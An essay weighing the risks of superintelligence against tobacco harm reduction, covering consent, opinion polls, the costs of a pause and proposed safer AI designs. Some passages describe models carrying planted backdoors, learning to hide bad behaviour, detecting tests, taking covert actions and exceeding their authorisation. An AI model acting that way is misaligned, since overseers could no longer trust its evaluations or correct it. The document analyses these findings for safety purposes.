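Developing superintelligence seems to impose a one-way risk, as flying does in Fletcher's pilot example. A farmer in Malawi imposes no risk of extinction on the staff of OpenAI. The risk may also be much larger than that of driving. Around 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so over ten years the roads kill about one American in 850. If Hubinger is right, AI's risk to each person over the same period is more than 80 times as great. His figure is a judgement, not based on statistics, but a developer who puts the risk at even a tenth of that is, by their own estimate, imposing a far larger risk than drivers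 do.

A developer's best reply is that the benefits might be enormous and might reach everybody. If AI cures cancer, the farmer gains as well. Such benefits could in principle meet Hansson's test. At present, though, the risk comes first, and nobody is bound to deliver the promised benefits. Guaranteed access to new medicines, or a public share of the profits, would make the exchange fairer but would not reduce the risk.

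Another substitute is hypothetical consent, which asks whether reasonable people would agree to the risk if someone put it to them fairly. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), had people choose the rules of society without knowing who they would be in it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all. It can still test whether a policy is fair. For AI, the answer depends almost entirely on how likely a catastrophe is. A reasonable person might accept a one-in-a-million chance of one in return for a cure for most diseases, but would probably refuse one in ten. Experts disagree about where in that range the risk lies, so a developer who relies on what reasonable people would accept is in practice relying on its own estimate. Few people would trust a cigarette company that used its own research to decide what risks smokers would accept.

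Hypothetical consent also obscures differences between people. An 85-year-old woman with a failing heart and a healthy 20-year-old student have very different reasons to gamble on a medical revolution, so neither could reasonably consent on behalf of the other.

### Leaving it to a vote

The remaining substitute is a democratic decision, which campaigners rely on most. The Statement on Superintelligence, which had more than 71,000 signatures by late 2026, calls for a ban that would be lifted only with scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in". When the Future of Life Institute announced the statement, it accused technology companies of going ahead without "broad public consent". In 2023, Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* criticized a handful of chief executives for deciding on everyone else's behalf that such AI should exist.

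Under the statement, superintelligence would stay banned until it was both safe and wanted by the public. The second condition draws the most scepticism. One reader of *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met such a test. Probably few did, at least at the start. But few inventors thought there was a serious chance that their technology would kill everyone, and the statement applies the test only to superintelligence.

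Another worry is that companies can manufacture buy-in, and tobacco companies were very good at persuading the public. In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo recalled hearing colleagues at OpenAI say that they needed to "sell the public" on human-level AI or people would be angry and not let them build it.

Polls give some idea of how far away strong buy-in is. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center poll, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, 2% too slowly and 19% at about the right pace, while 16% were unsure (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, asked nearly the same question in a poll that the Los Angeles Times reported in October, and 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats said too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

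Most Americans worry that AI models will harm people on their own initiative, but very few want to stop AI completely, according to a poll YouGov ran in September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most also think that the United States has to develop AI faster than China.

Majorities favour a pause when pollsters ask about it directly, though the wording of the questions encourages support. Data for Progress described a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to more than 1,300 likely voters, and 68% supported it while 25% opposed it. The question combined a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so we can't tell which policy respondents supported.

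Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute published. Before answering, respondents read that superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that its supporters promise enormous benefits and that its critics warn of extreme risks. Then 64% said that nobody should develop it at all, or that nobody should until it is shown to be safe and controllable. The people who would never allow it were 30% of the sample. Only 16% were content for companies to carry on as normal or go faster. Just under two-thirds also supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, but people could support several approaches at once, and regulating AI "like software" was more popular than the pause. This suggests that the public wants more control over AI but has not settled on how to get it.

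Polls don't decide policy, but the bill would at least put the question to elected representatives. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced it on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. In November the Democrats won the midterm elections, and technology shares fell sharply. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) quotes one observer who expects more regulation to slow frontier models slightly, and another who thinks data centres already under construction will keep new models coming through 2028. Americans voted on many things besides AI, so the result is weak evidence of what they want done about it.

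An American election also leaves out about 96% of the people at risk. Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) argues that if everyone a decision might affect deserves a say in it, almost everybody in the world deserves a say in almost everything. For most decisions this looks like a reason to drop the principle, but superintelligence does affect almost everybody. In early November 2026, Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* reported a poll of 1,800 Russians in which 59% called fears that AI could escape human control "rather justified" and 31% called them "rather exaggerated". None of the respondents had a vote in the American midterms, and no international body has offered them one.

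### What waiting costs, and who pays

Delay could also harm people who did not agree to it. About 60 million people die every year, mostly of disease. If advanced AI would find cures sooner, some patients would die because of a pause. These deaths are central to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation of the best time to launch such a system. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 83% of respondents said that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, a higher share than for any other benefit listed.

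In an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, two people disagreed about whether a delay of this kind harms anyone or only fails to help them. A critic of pausing said that if he got cancer and somebody stopped the cure from arriving in time, that person had harmed him. His opponent answered that nobody sues the scientist who retires a year before finding the cure, or the agency that refused her grant, though people do sue the factory whose chemicals gave them cancer. The critic thought a pause was different from retirement because the government would be using force, like a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. His opponent replied that a surgeon who walks out in the middle of an operation harms the patient without using force.

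By the end, the opponent and the critic disagreed less than they seemed to. The opponent conceded that a patient who dies has suffered a harm, but he blamed the disease, and said that calling regulation "harmful" unfairly raises the standard its supporters have to meet. He preferred Bostrom's word, "cost". The critic cared less about blame than about whether people die who could have lived.

The critic is right that a pause is more like blocking an ambulance than like retiring early. The government would be stopping someone who was ready to act, and most people would say that whoever blocks an ambulance harms the patient. But an ordinary ambulance endangers hardly anyone. Suppose this one carried a medicine that would cure the patient but might poison the whole town. The patient might still die if the ambulance were stopped, and anyone who orders it to stop should admit that. But he would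 have no right to the cure unless the town had accepted the danger.

How much harm a pause would do depends on what it forbids. Most proposals would leave existing models in use and allow narrow systems for medicine, so some of the research would continue. The cures at stake are those that only a more general and capable AI could find, and nobody knows how many there are.

A pause in AI would also burden people unequally, since the old and the sick have the most to lose from waiting. In the United States, people under 30 are more worried about AI than people over 60, as one would expect if each group were thinking of its own prospects. In Russia the pattern is reversed, with 68% of people over 60 calling the fears justified, against 49% of those under 30. So a politician who claims to be speeding up AI for the sake of the elderly should probably ask them whether they want that.

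A ban on vapes similarly harms smokers, some of whom will die because they could not get a less harmful product. Harm-reduction advocates are right to say so, and governments can respond by letting smokers buy vapes and take the remaining risk themselves. A dying patient might reasonably accept a one-in-ten chance of AI catastrophe in exchange for a cure, but no government could let him take that risk alone, because the catastrophe would also harm other people.

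## Is there a safer AI, as there is a safer nicotine product?

A government that lets smokers buy vapes relies on the factual claim that vaping does them much less harm than smoking. Anyone who wants developers to make AI safer instead of stopping needs a similar claim about some kind of AI. Vapes and snus remove the smoke, which is known to cause most of the damage, and researchers have measured what happens to people who use them.

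### How researchers tested the safer nicotine products

A vape helps a smoker only if he gives up cigarettes for it. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, updated its review *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking* in August 2026. The review covers 80 studies of 29,861 adults who smoked, and 11 of those studies, with 4,114 people, compared nicotine e-cigarettes with patches, gum and similar products. Of every 100 smokers who use e-cigarettes to quit, 8 to 10 might succeed for at least six months, compared with 6 of every 100 who use patches or gum. The reviewers are confident that this difference is real. They also estimate that 5 in 100 succeed with counselling alone or no help, but they are less sure of that comparison because the people in those studies knew which treatment they were getting.

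The advantage of vapes is modest, and about nine in ten smokers fail to quit even with one. Darush Attar-Zadeh, a respiratory pharmacist quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Vapes more effective than other smoking cessation methods, Cochrane review finds*, says the results do not prove vapes better than a patch combined with a faster-acting product and counselling. Trials of quitting are also a poor way to find harms that take a long time to appear. In the review's previous edition, *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, Lindson, Livingstone-Banks and colleagues (2025) found no evidence of serious harm but wanted longer and larger trials. They rated only 11 of its 104 studies as having a low risk of bias.

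Goniewicz, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of Nicotine and Toxicant Exposure in Users of Electronic Cigarettes*, measured 50 substances in urine that 5,105 American adults had given in 2013 and 2014. Of these adults, 2,411 only smoked, 247 only vaped, 792 did both and 1,655 had never used tobacco. The substances included NNAL, which the body makes from a carcinogen found in tobacco. People who only vaped had about 98% less of it than people who only smoked, but about five times as much as people who had never used tobacco. They also had slightly more lead and cadmium than never-users. Some of that may be left over from smoking, because 93% of the vapers used to smoke.

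A safer substitute may not reduce harm much if people use it alongside the original product. People who both smoked and vaped smoked about 15 cigarettes a day, as many as people who only smoked, and had higher levels of toxicants than people who only vaped.

This was a survey, so the vapers may have differed from the smokers in other ways, but randomised trials support the same conclusion. *Assessing biomarkers of exposure to carcinogens* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 18 trials of smokers who switched to vapes or heated tobacco, or who stopped. Those who switched completely to vapes had 68% less NNAL than those who went on smoking. Most of the trials lasted only five to seven days, and several of the researchers work for Smoore, which makes vaping devices. *Biomarkers of Toxicant Exposure among Youth* covers young people in Canada, England and the United States. Those who only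 vaped had significantly lower levels of four toxicants than those who smoked, and did not differ significantly from those who did neither. They had more exposure to a fifth toxicant, toluene.

Swedish men have used snus for generations, so its long-term risks are easier to study than those of vaping, which nobody has done for fifty years. In *Swedish snus use is associated with mortality*, Byhamre, Araghi and colleagues (2020) combined data on 169,103 men who had never smoked regularly, from eight Swedish studies that recruited people between 1978 and 2010. During follow-up, 10,928 of the men died. Men who used snus died at 1.28 times the rate of men who had never used tobacco, and the risk rose with the number of years they had used it. Snus users also drank more, but their death rate was still higher after the researchers adjusted for alcohol, education and exercise in the studies that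 recorded them.

Snus is therefore not harmless, though smokers die at two to three times the rate of people who have never smoked. In *Snus, nicotine pouches and cardiovascular disease*, Olsson, Tønnesen and colleagues (2026) report that Swedish snus users do not seem to have more heart attacks than other men, but may be more likely to die of one. The reviewers think that nicotine is the main cause of the extra heart risk, which matters for vapers because they take nicotine too. *Nicotine pouches, oral cancer and tobacco harm reduction* cites a pooled analysis of more than 418,000 Swedish men that found no significant link between snus and mouth cancer, an obvious worry with a product that sits under the lip.

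Sweden has the lowest smoking rate in the European Union, and Olsson and colleagues report that experts attribute this partly to snus. It is hard to say how large a part snus played. In *Changing smoking habits and the occurrence of lung cancer in Sweden* (2024), Järvholm, Hedman and colleagues found that cigarette sales fell from 1,800 per person in 1980 to 600 in 2021. But in *Swedish tobacco policy* (2024), Ermann and Klefbom of the Swedish Cancer Society credit the decline in smoking to smoke-free workplaces, an advertising ban, taxes and free help with quitting.

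The snus record is no guide to what decades of inhaling vapour will do to the lungs. Smoking-related cancers usually take decades to develop, and manufacturers keep changing devices and liquids, so a study of people who started in 2013 may not apply to people who start now. The 95% estimate that Gan complained about came from experts' judgement, because there were no long-term death rates among vapers to calculate it from. Still, the uncertainty is mostly about how much less harmful vaping is. Vapour has such lower levels of toxicants than smoke that few specialists expect vaping to be as deadly as smoking.

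### Candidates for a safer AI

AI researchers have not agreed on a cause of danger as clear as smoke is for cigarettes. Some worry that a superintelligence would pursue goals nobody intended, and others that people would use it to do terrible things. These dangers need different remedies, and the designs proposed as safer AI each remove something different.

The closest existing equivalent to a safer nicotine product is an ordinary frontier model with more safety training. Developers train it to refuse dangerous requests and stay within its instructions, and add filters that block some of its output. Such models are widely used, and safety training improves their behaviour. But it leaves their abilities in place and can miss a hidden flaw. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure computer code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses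 when it said 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. When the researchers trained the models against examples of bad behaviour, some learned to hide it better. The researchers planted the flaw themselves, so the experiment is evidence about the limits of safety training, not evidence that real products have such flaws.

A different approach is to leave out the most dangerous combination of abilities. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes human-level AI as combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would let companies build systems with one or two of these, which he calls Tool AI, but stop them from combining all three at or beyond the level of the best humans. For example, a system that designs drugs could be brilliant at chemistry and unable to do anything else. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban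 on superintelligence, so he has a stake in showing that people could have most of the benefits without it.

Narrow tools of this kind already work well. Aguirre points out that AI outperforms people at Go, chess, poker and drone racing. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, won its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Aguirre argues that a collection of such tools could do much of what people hope for from superintelligence, though nobody has shown that it could do everything. He also admits that Tool AI would be highly disruptive and would need careful management. A drug-design tool, for instance, could help somebody design a poison.

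Tool AI resembles a vape more than a safety-trained model does, because it removes the suspected source of the harm. But the suspicion rests on theory. Researchers followed large numbers of smokers to learn that smoke kills, whereas nobody has yet observed the combination of abilities that Aguirre fears.

Tool AI may also fail as a substitute because it does not give buyers what they want. Aguirre himself says that companies want to automate human labour to win a share of the $100 trillion the world economy produces each year. A tool that still needs a skilled person to operate it offers them less. The cigarette company Reynolds ran into this problem with Premier, which heated tobacco instead of burning it. Premier cost around $300 million to develop, according to GSTHR, the Global State of Tobacco Harm Reduction project. Smokers in the test markets disliked the taste and smell, and most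 gave up after one cigarette.

GSTHR is an advocate for safer nicotine products and should be read as one. Its grant comes from Global Action to End Smoking, formerly the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which Philip Morris International originally financed. GSTHR's history of the industry is nonetheless unflattering to cigarette companies, and much of it comes from their internal documents.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, proposes a third design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). It would be trained to understand the world and would have no goals to pursue in it. One part would form theories to explain its observations, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. A user could ask, for example, how likely a drug is to work. Scientist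 AI could also check the actions of other AI agents before they happen. It would estimate the chance that an action would cause serious harm, and a simple rule would block the action if that chance was too high.

In 2025 Bengio started a non-profit, LawZero, to build a Scientist AI, with donors that include the Future of Life Institute. The paper contains a design and a research plan. No public demonstration has yet shown a Scientist AI that matches frontier models, or that a highly capable version would still have no goals. Another objection, which also applies to Tool AI, is that anyone can turn a system that only answers questions into something like an agent by asking it what to do next, doing it, and asking again. Bengio and colleagues accept that people could misuse a Scientist AI this way, so somebody would have to control who could use it and how.

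Safer nicotine products also took a long time to develop. Herbert Gilbert patented a smokeless cigarette in 1963, but it contained no nicotine and never went into production. Another forty years passed before Hon Lik filed his patent. A good idea for safer AI might take less time to become a product, but developers cannot yet switch to the AI proposed in Bengio's paper, just as smokers could not switch to Gilbert's device.

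### Why AI is harder to test

Even a finished design would be hard to test the way researchers test vapes. A vape sold next year will work much like one sold this year, and so will people's lungs, but a new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei cites Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, as proof that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, the company expected serious risks but was much less sure what form they would take or how best to test for them.

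The failure that alarms people most is a model that could take control from humans and would try to. A weaker model has no chance of succeeding, so researchers can learn little from its good behaviour about what a stronger one would do. They can look for early warning signs, such as lying to testers or going beyond instructions. Goniewicz and colleagues did something similar when they measured NNAL instead of waiting for cancers. But NNAL is a useful sign only because many years of research on smokers had already tied the chemical behind it to cancer. No such research connects a model's small lies today with a later disaster.

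Researchers also can't directly compare superintelligence built with safeguards to superintelligence built without them. Byhamre and colleagues needed data on nearly 11,000 deaths to measure a 28% difference in death rates between two groups of men. A similar study of superintelligence would require a group of Earths for each case.

AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, a further problem that has no equivalent in medical tests such as urine analysis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts with Bengio as chair, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. As a result, dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

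Tests can still find danger. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. In late September The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved it, and Reuters summarised the story in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. During the tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Outsiders know about these internal tests only through press reports, so they can't judge how serious the failures were. But OpenAI gave up a planned release because of them, which is strong evidence that it took the tests seriously.

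A bad result like this is more informative than a good one. A model that recognises a test has reason to behave better than usual, so testers should take misbehaviour seriously when it happens anyway. They still have to make sure that the model wasn't confused by an artificial situation or playing along with what looked like a story. A good result has more possible explanations. The model may be safe, it may lack the ability to do the harmful thing, the testers may have asked the wrong questions, or the model may have realised it was being tested.

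For this reason some people want developers to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called for safety cases in September 2026. The developer has to explain why a good test result is reassuring, not just report it. It might argue that the model is too weak to do serious harm, that outside controls would catch it if it tried, or that its intentions are good. The argument from weakness is the easiest to support today, but it stops working as models improve. Controls are harder to rely on when the model is cleverer than the people who designed them. Good intentions are the hardest to show, because a model with bad intentions could pass the same tests.

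### The low-tar cigarette

Low-tar, or "light", cigarettes misled health officials because the government's test did not copy how people smoke. Its machine took puffs of a fixed size at fixed intervals, and tiny holes in the filters let in air that diluted the smoke. Smokers wanted their usual dose of nicotine, so they took deeper puffs, smoked more, or covered the holes with their fingers or lips. In 1976 Ernest Pepples, the chief lawyer of the cigarette company Brown & Williamson, wrote that most people who smoked filter cigarettes were getting as much tar and nicotine as from a regular cigarette, or more.

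Companies also designed cigarettes to do well on the test. In the early 1980s Brown & Williamson advertised its Barclay brand as 99% tar free. Reynolds complained to the Federal Trade Commission that Brown & Williamson had designed Barclay to cheat the machines. As a competitor, Reynolds had an interest in saying so, but Kozlowski and Abrams make the same charge against the industry as a whole. Some attempts at safety added a new danger. In the 1950s the maker of Kent cigarettes promoted their filters as protecting health, but the filters contained asbestos.

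An AI model that behaves well only under test would be dangerous in much the same way, because people would trust it too much. Testers might fail to copy what ordinary users do, as the cigarette machine failed to copy smokers. A developer might also train its model, deliberately or not, to do well on particular tests.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how this might look. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models to read and apply written rules against acting covertly. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as withholding information from its user, in 13% of tests before the training and 0.4% afterwards. But the trained model also showed more awareness that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more often when the researchers altered its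 reasoning to remove that awareness. So the training appears to have helped, though probably by less than the measured drop. Similarly, a smoker's tar intake might have fallen a little when he switched brands, but by much less than the tar figure on the packet did.

The parallel is imperfect because a cigarette cannot detect that a machine is testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars, which caused a scandal in 2015, are a closer parallel. Their software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution until the test was over. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do this, whereas an AI model could learn during training to recognise tests and behave differently during them, even if its developer was honest.

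Researchers eventually exposed the low-tar cigarette by studying smokers instead of the machine, and the urine samples from vapers are useful for the same reason. The equivalent for AI is to watch what models do in ordinary work, build tests that look exactly like ordinary work, and study the computations inside the model. Researchers and developers already do some of each with today's models. AI testers also have an advantage over the officials who began testing tar in 1967, because they already know that models can defeat their tests, while those officials had no idea that smokers would defeat the machine.

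But the studies of smokers took decades, and they worked only because smokers kept dying at about the same rate. Watching a model in ordinary use will catch common, small failures, but it is a poor way to discover a failure that happens once and leaves nobody able to correct it.

### Is it enough to be safer than the alternative?

A defender of harm reduction could say that this sets the bar too high, because a vape only has to be safer than a cigarette. Nicola Lindson, who led the Cochrane review, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that nicotine vapes are unlikely to be completely free of risk but that their advantage over smoking is "the most important comparison" for people who still smoke. By the same reasoning, a model with good safeguards does not have to be proved safe, only safer than whatever people would use without it.

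Amodei makes a version of this argument. He thinks the best comparison for AI, for now, is with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which societies allow even though badly designed ones can kill large numbers of people. He wants qualified outsiders to test models above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that would speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed. Amodei runs a company whose models would have to pass these tests, and he would profit from selling the ones that did. He accepts that the most powerful systems may soon look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials".

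The argument from relative safety is a good one for today's models. Developers can compare a new model with the one it replaces, or test the same model with and without its safeguards, and the differences they find are often large. Caution also has a smaller downside here than it does with tobacco. A ban on vapes leaves smokers with cigarettes, but when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, a slightly older model.

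The harm-reduction argument is much weaker for superintelligence, because no unsafe version is in use for a safer one to replace. Developers can compare their own plans with an unsafe system they expect a rival to build, but then their case depends on that forecast as well as on their safeguards. They also need to know that the safeguards would work on a system far more capable than any they have tested. Partial safeguards may not give even partial protection if a single failure would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

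Tool AI and Scientist AI have a better claim to be safer than a superintelligent agent, because they would lack the agency that many researchers fear. This advantage depends on developers building them instead of the agent. A company that sold a careful scientific assistant while training an autonomous superintelligence would be like the smokers who bought a vape and kept smoking 15 cigarettes a day.

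## What changes when the harm is a catastrophe?

Health officials who support vaping expect that some smokers will buy a vape and keep smoking, and that some teenagers who would never have used nicotine will start. They can accept this if vapes prevent more deaths than they cause, and they can estimate both numbers. The same comparison is much harder to trust for AI, because a single failure could kill everyone.

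### Counting deaths from tobacco

In an invented example, half of 1,000,000 smokers will die of smoking if they carry on, which makes 500,000 deaths. (Half is cautious, since the Royal College of Physicians puts it at two in three.) If 400,000 of the million switch completely to a product with a tenth of the risk, about 20,000 of them will die from the new product, and 300,000 of the remaining smokers will die from cigarettes. The total falls to 320,000, so the product saves 180,000 lives.

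New users reduce that gain. If people who never smoked take up the product and face the same 5% risk, 3.6 million of them, or nine for every smoker who switched, would cause 180,000 deaths and cancel the gain. Britain seems to be far from that number, because people who have quit smoking with a vape far outnumber never-smokers who vape. But new users who move on to cigarettes face a 50% risk, so only 360,000 of them would cancel the gain.

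Researchers have done this calculation in more detail for the United States, and they disagree. Levy and colleagues (2018), in *Potential deaths averted in USA by replacing cigarettes with e-cigarettes*, supposed that vapes replaced most cigarettes over ten years. They calculated that 6.6 million fewer Americans would die early if vaping carries 5% of the excess risk of smoking, and 1.6 million fewer under more pessimistic assumptions, including 40% of that risk. They did not predict that smokers would switch on this scale.

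In *Quantifying population-level health benefits and harms of e-cigarette use in the United States*, Soneji and colleagues (2018) used 2014 vaping patterns to estimate the effects of a year of vaping. They estimated that it would lead only 2,070 more smokers to quit for at least seven years, while 168,000 more young people would eventually become daily smokers. They calculated a loss of about 1.5 million years of life, even though they assumed that vaping does only 5% as much harm as smoking. In *E-Cigarettes* (2019), Warner and Mendez assumed instead that vaping makes smokers 10% more likely to quit and young people 2% more likely to start smoking. They found a gain of 3.3 million years of life by 2070, and a slight gain even in their worst case.

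All three groups agreed that vaping is much less harmful than smoking. They differed mainly over how many smokers vapes help to quit and how many teenagers they lead to cigarettes, and researchers can measure both. Since 2018, the Cochrane reviewers have become confident that vapes help some smokers quit. In the US government's National Youth Tobacco Survey, the share of high-school students who had smoked a cigarette in the past month fell from 9.2% in 2014 to 1.7% in 2024. It might have fallen without vapes too, perhaps even faster. But a large wave of new teenage smokers would have shown up by now, so Soneji and colleagues were probably too pessimistic. If they had been right, the surveys would have shown it, and governments could have restricted vapes more tightly.

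### What the sum depends on

The tobacco calculation works because smokers die independently of one another. Individual luck averages out over a million people, so a researcher who knows the risk can predict the number of deaths fairly well, and one who has the risk wrong will eventually notice.

A 1% chance that AI kills everyone and a certainty that it kills 1% of people both come to 82 million expected deaths. But survivors of the second could work out what had gone wrong and change the rules. After an extinction nobody could do that, and nobody else would be born. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger one ends human history.

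Expected deaths are still meaningful when an event can happen only once, just as the odds matter to a patient who will have a single operation. But her surgeon can estimate those odds because thousands of other people have had the same operation, and no such record exists for superintelligence.

The tobacco calculation also depends on partial success being worth something. Each smoker who switches lowers expected deaths by the same amount, so a campaign that reaches half as many smokers does half as much good. For an individual smoker, though, the benefit of cutting down isn't proportional. Hackshaw and colleagues (2018), in *Low cigarette consumption and risk of coronary heart disease and stroke*, found that one cigarette a day carries around half the excess risk of 20 a day, so a smoker who gives up 95% of his cigarettes keeps about half of the extra risk to his heart. Health advocates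 urge people to switch completely for this reason, and partial care with AI could bring even less benefit.

Finally, the sum depends on officials having time to correct mistakes. There were still smokers to help when researchers found that light cigarettes were no safer than regular ones, but there might be nobody left to help after a mistake about superintelligence.

### One per cent a year

In an online debate about AI, one participant warned against treating extinction as an ordinary harm. He was criticising those who care only about people alive today. People with that view might support slowing AI down only if each year of delay cut the risk of extinction by more than 1 percentage point. The threshold is near that level because about 0.7% of the world's population dies each year and advanced AI might save many of them. He thought humanity would probably be extinct within a century if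 it consistently acted on this rule.

His arithmetic is right if the risk recurs every year. With a 99% chance of surviving each year, the chance of surviving 100 years is 0.99^100, or about 37%. It falls to half after 69 years. A risk that sounds small enough to accept in any one year becomes very large over a lifetime, just as a smoker's risk builds up even though each cigarette adds little.

Another participant replied that nobody was proposing to repeat the gamble, because someone who wanted people alive today to live for a thousand years would not keep taking risks that would probably kill them. He also expected AI to be the only big choice of this kind, so there would be no further gambles to add up.

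The reply is correct about the rule. Suppose the risk is 20% today and a year's delay would remove 0.9 percentage points of it. Someone who followed the rule would refuse to wait and would take a 20% risk once, which may be reckless but isn't a 1% risk every year. The compounding sum better describes developers who keep training more capable models without knowing which will be dangerous. Their risks would compound if each generation carried its own 1% risk and surviving one did nothing to make the next safer. This would end if somebody built a safe superintelligence that could protect people from the rest, or if everyone stopped training more capable models.

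People also differ widely over how much extinction risk a year of faster progress is worth. In a similar debate, one participant would accept about 0.1 percentage points, mostly because waiting leaves the world exposed to wars and other disasters. If deaths were the only harm from waiting, he would accept just 0.002 points. Someone else thought society's limit was nearer 0.01, and a third person suspected that common sense would put it closer to 1. The highest of these figures is 500 times the lowest. Medical evidence can't settle this, because much of the disagreement is about how much future generations matter.

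### Can a careful developer fail as badly as a careless one?

Joe Rogero, who works on communications at MIRI, thinks being more careful than one's competitors may achieve nothing. In *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (2025), he advises software engineers not to take jobs at these labs. He argues that making a superintelligence safe is much harder than building one, and that companies spend most of their effort on building. In the discussion that followed, he said that if Anthropic built superintelligence about as fast as everyone else, everybody would die, however hard it had tried to make the system safe. He thought Anthropic could not slow down for long on its own because investors would leave.

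On this view, safety work on a superintelligence saves no one unless it reaches a threshold. A vape that gives off 10% less of the toxic chemicals is probably a little better than one that doesn't, but a superintelligence that needs ten safeguards and has nine may escape human control just as surely as if it had none.

One critic accused Rogero of being selectively fatalistic. He said that if frontier developers have even a 20% chance of building an aligned superintelligence, an employee who raised it to 20.01% would have done something incredible. With 8.2 billion people alive, that increase amounts to 820,000 expected lives. The critic also thought that developers had already aligned today's models better than anyone would have imagined ten years earlier. Others answered that this success is weak evidence about a superintelligence, and that today's models still flatter their users and can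 be tricked into breaking their rules. An extra employee might also help a company go faster, which would leave everyone else less time to find a solution.

Partial efforts still have value when the outcome is all or nothing, if nobody knows how much work is enough. Suppose making superintelligence safe will take between 0 and 50 years of work at the present rate, with every length of time in that range equally likely. A company that has done four years of work has an 8% chance of having done enough, and a company that has done five has a 10% chance. Each year adds 2 percentage points.

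Rogero also needs to show that the work required is almost certainly far more than any company will do at its present speed. His main evidence is that no developer has outlined a workable way to align AI that is smarter than humans. That is a good reason to think the problem is hard, but not to be nearly certain that a careful company would fail. The same example gives the developers little reassurance, because the more careful company still has a 90% chance of failing. Ten more years of safety work during a pause would triple its chance of success.

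Rogero objects to doing alignment work inside a company that is racing to build superintelligence, not to partial measures in general. In another comment he said that he supports many forms of alignment work and thinks they are worth exploring, though he expects most of them to fail.

### What partial safety is worth

If safeguards cut the chance of extinction even slightly, from 20% to 18%, they would save 164 million lives in expectation, given a world population of 8.2 billion. That is nearly three years of deaths from all causes worldwide. Levy and colleagues' most optimistic forecast for replacing cigarettes in the United States was 6.6 million premature deaths averted. Dismissing the improvement because 18% is still appalling would repeat the "NO WAY!" mistake about smokeless tobacco.

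The figure of 164 million lives is an average, and no single outcome would be close to it. In 98 of 100 cases the safeguards would change nothing, because the AI would have been safe without them or would have killed everyone despite them. In the other two they would save everybody. A developer would therefore find it very hard to prove afterwards that its safeguards had worked, whereas a health ministry can count the smokers who are still alive.

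The remaining 18% risk is also very large, at almost 1.5 billion expected deaths. A developer that has cut the risk from 20% to 18% can reasonably claim to have helped, but it has a weak case that superintelligence is now safe enough to build. It would still need a reason not to wait until the risk is lower.

Safeguards could also cancel their own benefit, as vapes would if enough never-smokers took them up. That would take 3.6 million new users in the tobacco example, but it could take only one new project in AI. If better safeguards persuaded another company that building superintelligence was safe enough, and its project carried a separate risk of only 2.5%, the total risk would be back at 20%. If the new project were as dangerous as the existing one, at 18%, the total would be about 33%. These figures assume the two projects would fail independently. If both relied on the same safeguards,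 which could fail in both at once, the total would rise by less.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

People who oppose a long pause make their own calculation, which counts everyone who will die while humanity waits. Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make people worry about superintelligence, gives the most detailed version in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). In 2003 he argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely, because so many people might live in the future. In the newer paper, he leaves future people out and asks what would be best for those alive now.

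Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will die without it. In tobacco terms, he treats humanity as a smoker rather than a never-smoker. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and ageing, and a superintelligence might be able to cure both. He therefore rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player can stay safe by not playing.

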